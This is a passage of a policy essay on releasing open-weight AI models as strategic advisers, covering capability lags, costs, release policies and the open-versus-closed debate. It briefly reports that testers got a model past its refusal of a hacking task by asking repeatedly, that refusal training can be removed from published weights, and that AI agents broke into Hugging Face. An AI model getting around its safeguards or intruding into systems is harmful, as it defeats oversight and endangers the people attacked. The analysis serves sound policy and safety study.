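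Other developers publish a model's weights, though Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that they seldom also share the training data and code, as the builders of Apertus do. An office with its own copy can keep its questions private, and nobody outside it can change the copy or switch it off. But the office has to supply the machines, the technicians and the instructions that turn a model into an adviser.

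A published forecast requires none of this. If a public website gives a 30% chance that the environmental agency will close, the aide can learn this as quickly as the president's staff, and looking it up reveals little about her plans. But other people choose the questions, and no website is likely to forecast whether a particular legislator would trade her vote for a hospital. If one did, the president could read it too. Published data, such as the agency's accounts, may contain the fact that decides the dispute, but someone still has to find it.

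Only published weights give an office an adviser that is both private and permanent, so the argument over open release is mostly about them.

### How far open-weight models trail

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, the best open-weight model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. This is a lenient standard, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the lag was six months.

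The gap between open and closed models may be larger than the index shows. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and the index can't include those models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports on GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tested GLM-5.2 on a wider range of abilities and found it similar overall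 to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The table adds a later estimate from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many tests combined | The best on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter standard) | Epoch AI |
| Many tests combined | GLM-5.2 (June) | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | 4 months | AISI |
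| Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 (June) | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking tests combined | GLM-5.3 (August) | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI found lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its measure the gap in hacking ability has narrowed. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and none of these figures measures strategic advice. In the bargaining tests described earlier, an open-weight model came within a point of the best closed one, so a lag on general tests may not put a negotiator at much of a disadvantage.

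Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is weaker. An office that used that much every night would pay about $31,000, $17,000 or $430 a year. If it wanted a hundred times as much, GLM-5.2 would cost $1.7 million, which a president's office can afford and a small committee can't. (Advice involves a different mix of reading and writing from hacking, so real bills would differ.)

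These prices also assume that the office sends its questions to the developer. To keep them private, it has to run the model on machines it controls, which cost nearly the same whether busy or idle. A committee that asks ten questions a day pays far more for each answer than a ministry that keeps its machines working all night. The committee can avoid this expense by using a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

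### A treaty and a crisis

Suppose the island state negotiates a fishing treaty over three years, and its free adviser is always four months behind the large state's. If the large state's adviser can spot a trap in a draft today, the island's should be able to spot it in four months, and the island can then ask for a change. The lag matters mainly for text added in the last four months, a ninth of the negotiation, so the large state has an incentive to save its traps for then. The island could insist that nobody add new text shortly before signing, which would protect it better than a newer model.

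In a crisis that lasts ten days, the island has no time to catch up. If the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, an adviser four months behind can handle tasks only half as long, and one seven months behind less than a third as long. This could be a serious handicap if the large state's staff spend each night testing hundreds of possible moves. But the large state can't order anyone to switch off a model that runs on the island's own computers. An older adviser that the staff know well may serve the island better than a stronger one that stops working on the third day.

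In the early months of the budget dispute, the legislature's staff can use a slightly outdated model to study accounts and past votes. But in the last week before the agency closes, the president's AI adviser may find offers that the staff's model can't evaluate in time.

All of this assumes that AI keeps improving at roughly its current pace. If automated research brought years of progress in a few months, as Davidson thinks possible, a four-month lag would be enormous, and even a slow treaty negotiation might not leave enough time.

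### Who gains from a free model

Open release may help strong actors most. Sharp and colleagues argue that it lowers the barrier to innovation for well-resourced actors, because the difficulty shifts to having the computing power and expertise to deploy a model. A president's budget office can train a free model further on years of unpublished accounts, run several hundred copies and hire people to correct its mistakes, while a committee with two aides will probably type questions into a chat window. An intelligence agency may gain even more, since its rules may forbid sending secret files to a company's servers, and it can run an open model on its own.

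Whether this makes the weaker side worse off depends on what each side had before the release. The table uses the simple contest formula, with starting strengths of 60 for the president and 40 for the legislature. The other numbers are invented.

| Before the release | What the free model changes | Legislature's chance before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an adviser | It triples the president's strength and adds half to the legislature's | 40% | 25% |
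| The president has a closed adviser that triples his strength | It triples the legislature's strength | 18% | 40% |
| The same | It triples the legislature's strength, and the president gains another fifth by training it on secret files | 18% | 36% |

A free model helps the weaker side most when the stronger side already has something as good. This is probably the usual case in rich countries in 2026, since a president's office can buy the best models on sale. The first row may be closer to the truth in a country where the government had no good adviser that it trusted with its files. Even in the second row, the legislature has to use the free model as well as the president uses his, and the Kenyan business trial suggests that weaker users may not manage this.

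### The case against release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that when a company releases a model in an uncontrolled manner, "It's entirely out of your hands." He meant that the company loses a closed developer's ability to monitor how people use a model, revoke their access and change what the model will do. According to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, he also said that the risks from the open models of the time were relatively limited.

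AISI also argues that once weights are public, people can copy them and run them on private systems that nobody monitors, and no later decision can reverse this. It adds that developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply without undoing the training, by asking a few more times.

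The danger of openly releasing an adviser is that hostile groups and governments get the same help as everyone else. Suppose a militia leader asks which village elders he should bribe and which he should threaten. A company that saw the request could close his account, but nobody sees what he asks a downloaded copy. A government could likewise use its own copy to plan how to split its opposition, and a foreign state couldn't cut off its access. It would also be very difficult to keep leaders from getting an adviser willing to suggest a coup, since people can often remove an openly released model's refusals.

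Open release also lets any opponent test its moves on a copy of an adviser, as a company could if a regulator used the company's model. If the president's staff know which free model the legislature uses, they can try several hundred offers on their own copy and send one that the copy recommends accepting. Like the regulator, the legislature would need secret instructions and a second model as defences.

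### What hostile users already have

Defenders of open release usually reply that critics should count only the risk a release adds. A hostile government already has human strategists and may have models of its own, so a free adviser adds little. A militia has more to gain, because it may never have employed an analyst. Neither gains much from a new model weaker than one it can already download.

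The Chinese developer DeepSeek applied this reasoning in a policy it published in December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company assesses each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It tests the weights without the safeguards it uses on its own website, because downloaded copies won't have them.

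| The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety tests |
| At least equal to the strongest open-weight model | Further analysis, safeguards and approval |
| At least equal to the frontier | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

One weakness of this approach is that every release changes what counts as already available. If five companies each publish a model slightly better than the last, no single release adds much risk, but together they may add a lot. DeepSeek's extra checks on models that beat the open-weight record help with this, but 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the ethics committee that has to approve such releases consists of at least seven members from DeepSeek's own teams. 刘 also doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises that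 conflict with their commercial interests.

The policy also distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that tends to. This distinction is sensible for a service that DeepSeek runs, but less reassuring for published weights, because someone who downloads them may be able to train the tendency back in.

### Delayed release and trusted users

In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", the company wrote in its description of *GLM-5.3*. Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, and Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with few restrictions, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts.

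A delay helps against hacking because defenders can use the time to fix flaws, although two weeks may be too short. Epoch AI later found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Strategic advice has no equivalent of a software fix. If a new model can find the offer that splits a legislature, two weeks' notice won't remove the disagreement that the offer exploits. The delay would help mainly if the legislature could use the model during that time to learn what offers to expect.

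Access by trust level means giving a model's more dangerous functions only to approved users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two such levels for people who defend computer systems. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI argues for a middle way between unrestricted release and confining these abilities to a few selected organisations. Open-weight models limit how long this approach can work. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, says that after the company restricted its hacking functions to trusted defenders, other companies released open-weight models whose abilities were only a few months behind. OpenAI sells closed models, but the measured lags support his claim.

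Granting access by level of trust works better for hacking tools than for strategic advisers. A hospital that requests hacking tools for defense can show that it owns the network it wants to protect. In the budget dispute, the president and the legislature both have a legitimate use for an adviser, and each would like the other not to have one. If a government or a company friendly to it decides who is trustworthy, the opposition may wait a long time for approval. Guaranteed access for the legislature would avoid this problem, but an unregistered protest movement would still need an openly released model.

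### Restriction and control

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that Amodei exaggerates the dangers to get open models outlawed and "stay in control". He compared outlawing them to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing in Arabic script, though NDTV points out that those restrictions were more complicated than a simple ban. Amodei said in July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good.

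LeCun can't prove Amodei's motives, but part of his argument doesn't depend on them. If a law stopped the release of strong open-weight models, the companies that sell closed models would own the best advisers, even if lawmakers cared only about safety. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes a similar argument about governments. The institute accepts that there are valid concerns about cybersecurity and about Chinese models in some infrastructure, but it considers restriction the greater danger because open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information.

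Davidson's work supports part of this argument. He told Filan that people attempting an executive coup could gain a big strategic advantage by controlling powerful AI and denying their opponents anything similar. Publishing the weights of an equally good adviser would prevent them from denying it to opponents. But Davidson and colleagues don't favour releasing everything, and extremely strong persuasion is the one strategic ability they might withhold. When Filan asked how much evidence there was that AI would be useful for political manoeuvring, Davidson began with studies of persuasion, the same ability that he and his colleagues hesitate to share.

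Supporters of open models can also point to a recent attack on the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke into the company in July 2026, and it used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal group can. The example shows that a free model can help a victim, though most victims lack Hugging Face's AI expertise.

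Open release doesn't free weak actors from depending on others, either. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make several of the best open-weight models, are all Chinese. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that China's leader, Xi Jinping, both encouraged open source and called for security and control in a July speech. Webster thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two. The United States might also restrict the use of Chinese models. When Fortune (2026) asked Brockman about reported proposals to ban American companies from using them, he said that democratising AI was very important but did not say that he opposed a ban.

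If Chinese releases stopped, copies people had already downloaded would keep working. But if nobody else filled the gap, a four-month lag would grow to 16 months within a year. A legislature that relies on free advisers to keep pace with the president therefore depends on a few companies continuing to publish them.

### Comparing advice with hacking and biological weapons

An AI strategic adviser is probably less dangerous to release than an AI with a strong ability to hack or make biological weapons. A hacker can attack thousands of computers without anyone's cooperation, and a pathogen spreads without its victims' consent, but a strategist's plan usually needs money, votes or soldiers, which people can refuse to provide. Opponents with the same adviser can also foresee the plan and prepare for it, so releasing the adviser to everyone removes part of the advantage it gives each user.

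This cancelling fails when the victims can't use the adviser. The villagers whom the militia threatens may have no computer, and a banned opposition party may not dare to use a computer that the police could seize. Advice can also make a weapon more harmful, for example by helping a group that has a pathogen decide where to release it. Open release is therefore safer where both sides of a contest can organise openly than where one side can already use violence without punishment.

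*Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes that openness should depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Developers know roughly how to do this for hacking. In AISI's simulated attack, testers can see how many of the 32 steps a model completes and estimate how long a human would take. Strategic plans have no comparable measure, because success also depends on luck and the strength of the opponent, and nobody sees what would have happened without the adviser. Suppose an adviser raises its user's chance of winning political disputes from 50% to 60%. To detect this reliably, testers would need nearly 400 disputes with the adviser and as many without it, but a legislature has only one budget dispute a year.

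Testers can still use narrower measures, such as forecasting scores, simulated bargaining and persuasion experiments. The British persuasion study measured real changes of opinion, but it needed thousands of participants, which a developer can't easily recruit for every new version. Of the four areas DeepSeek's policy covers, harmful manipulation is the closest to strategic advice, but a model might pass a manipulation test and still be very good at advising an autocrat on which allies to drop first.

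Strategic ability also tends to come with more dangerous abilities. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the extra training GLM-5.3 received improved both its coding and its hacking. A company that runs a closed model can sell the advice and block the hacking, but once people can download the weights, they can remove the block. A developer who wants to release an adviser without also releasing a capable hacking tool therefore has to publish a model that never learned to hack well.

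A smaller model might be good enough, as Google's Gemma 4 was in the bargaining tests. Before publishing such a model, a developer could remove its refusals, test it on hacking and compare its results with those of the best open-weight model already available. If the smaller model did much worse at hacking and about as well at bargaining, releasing it would give the island a useful adviser while helping hackers very little.
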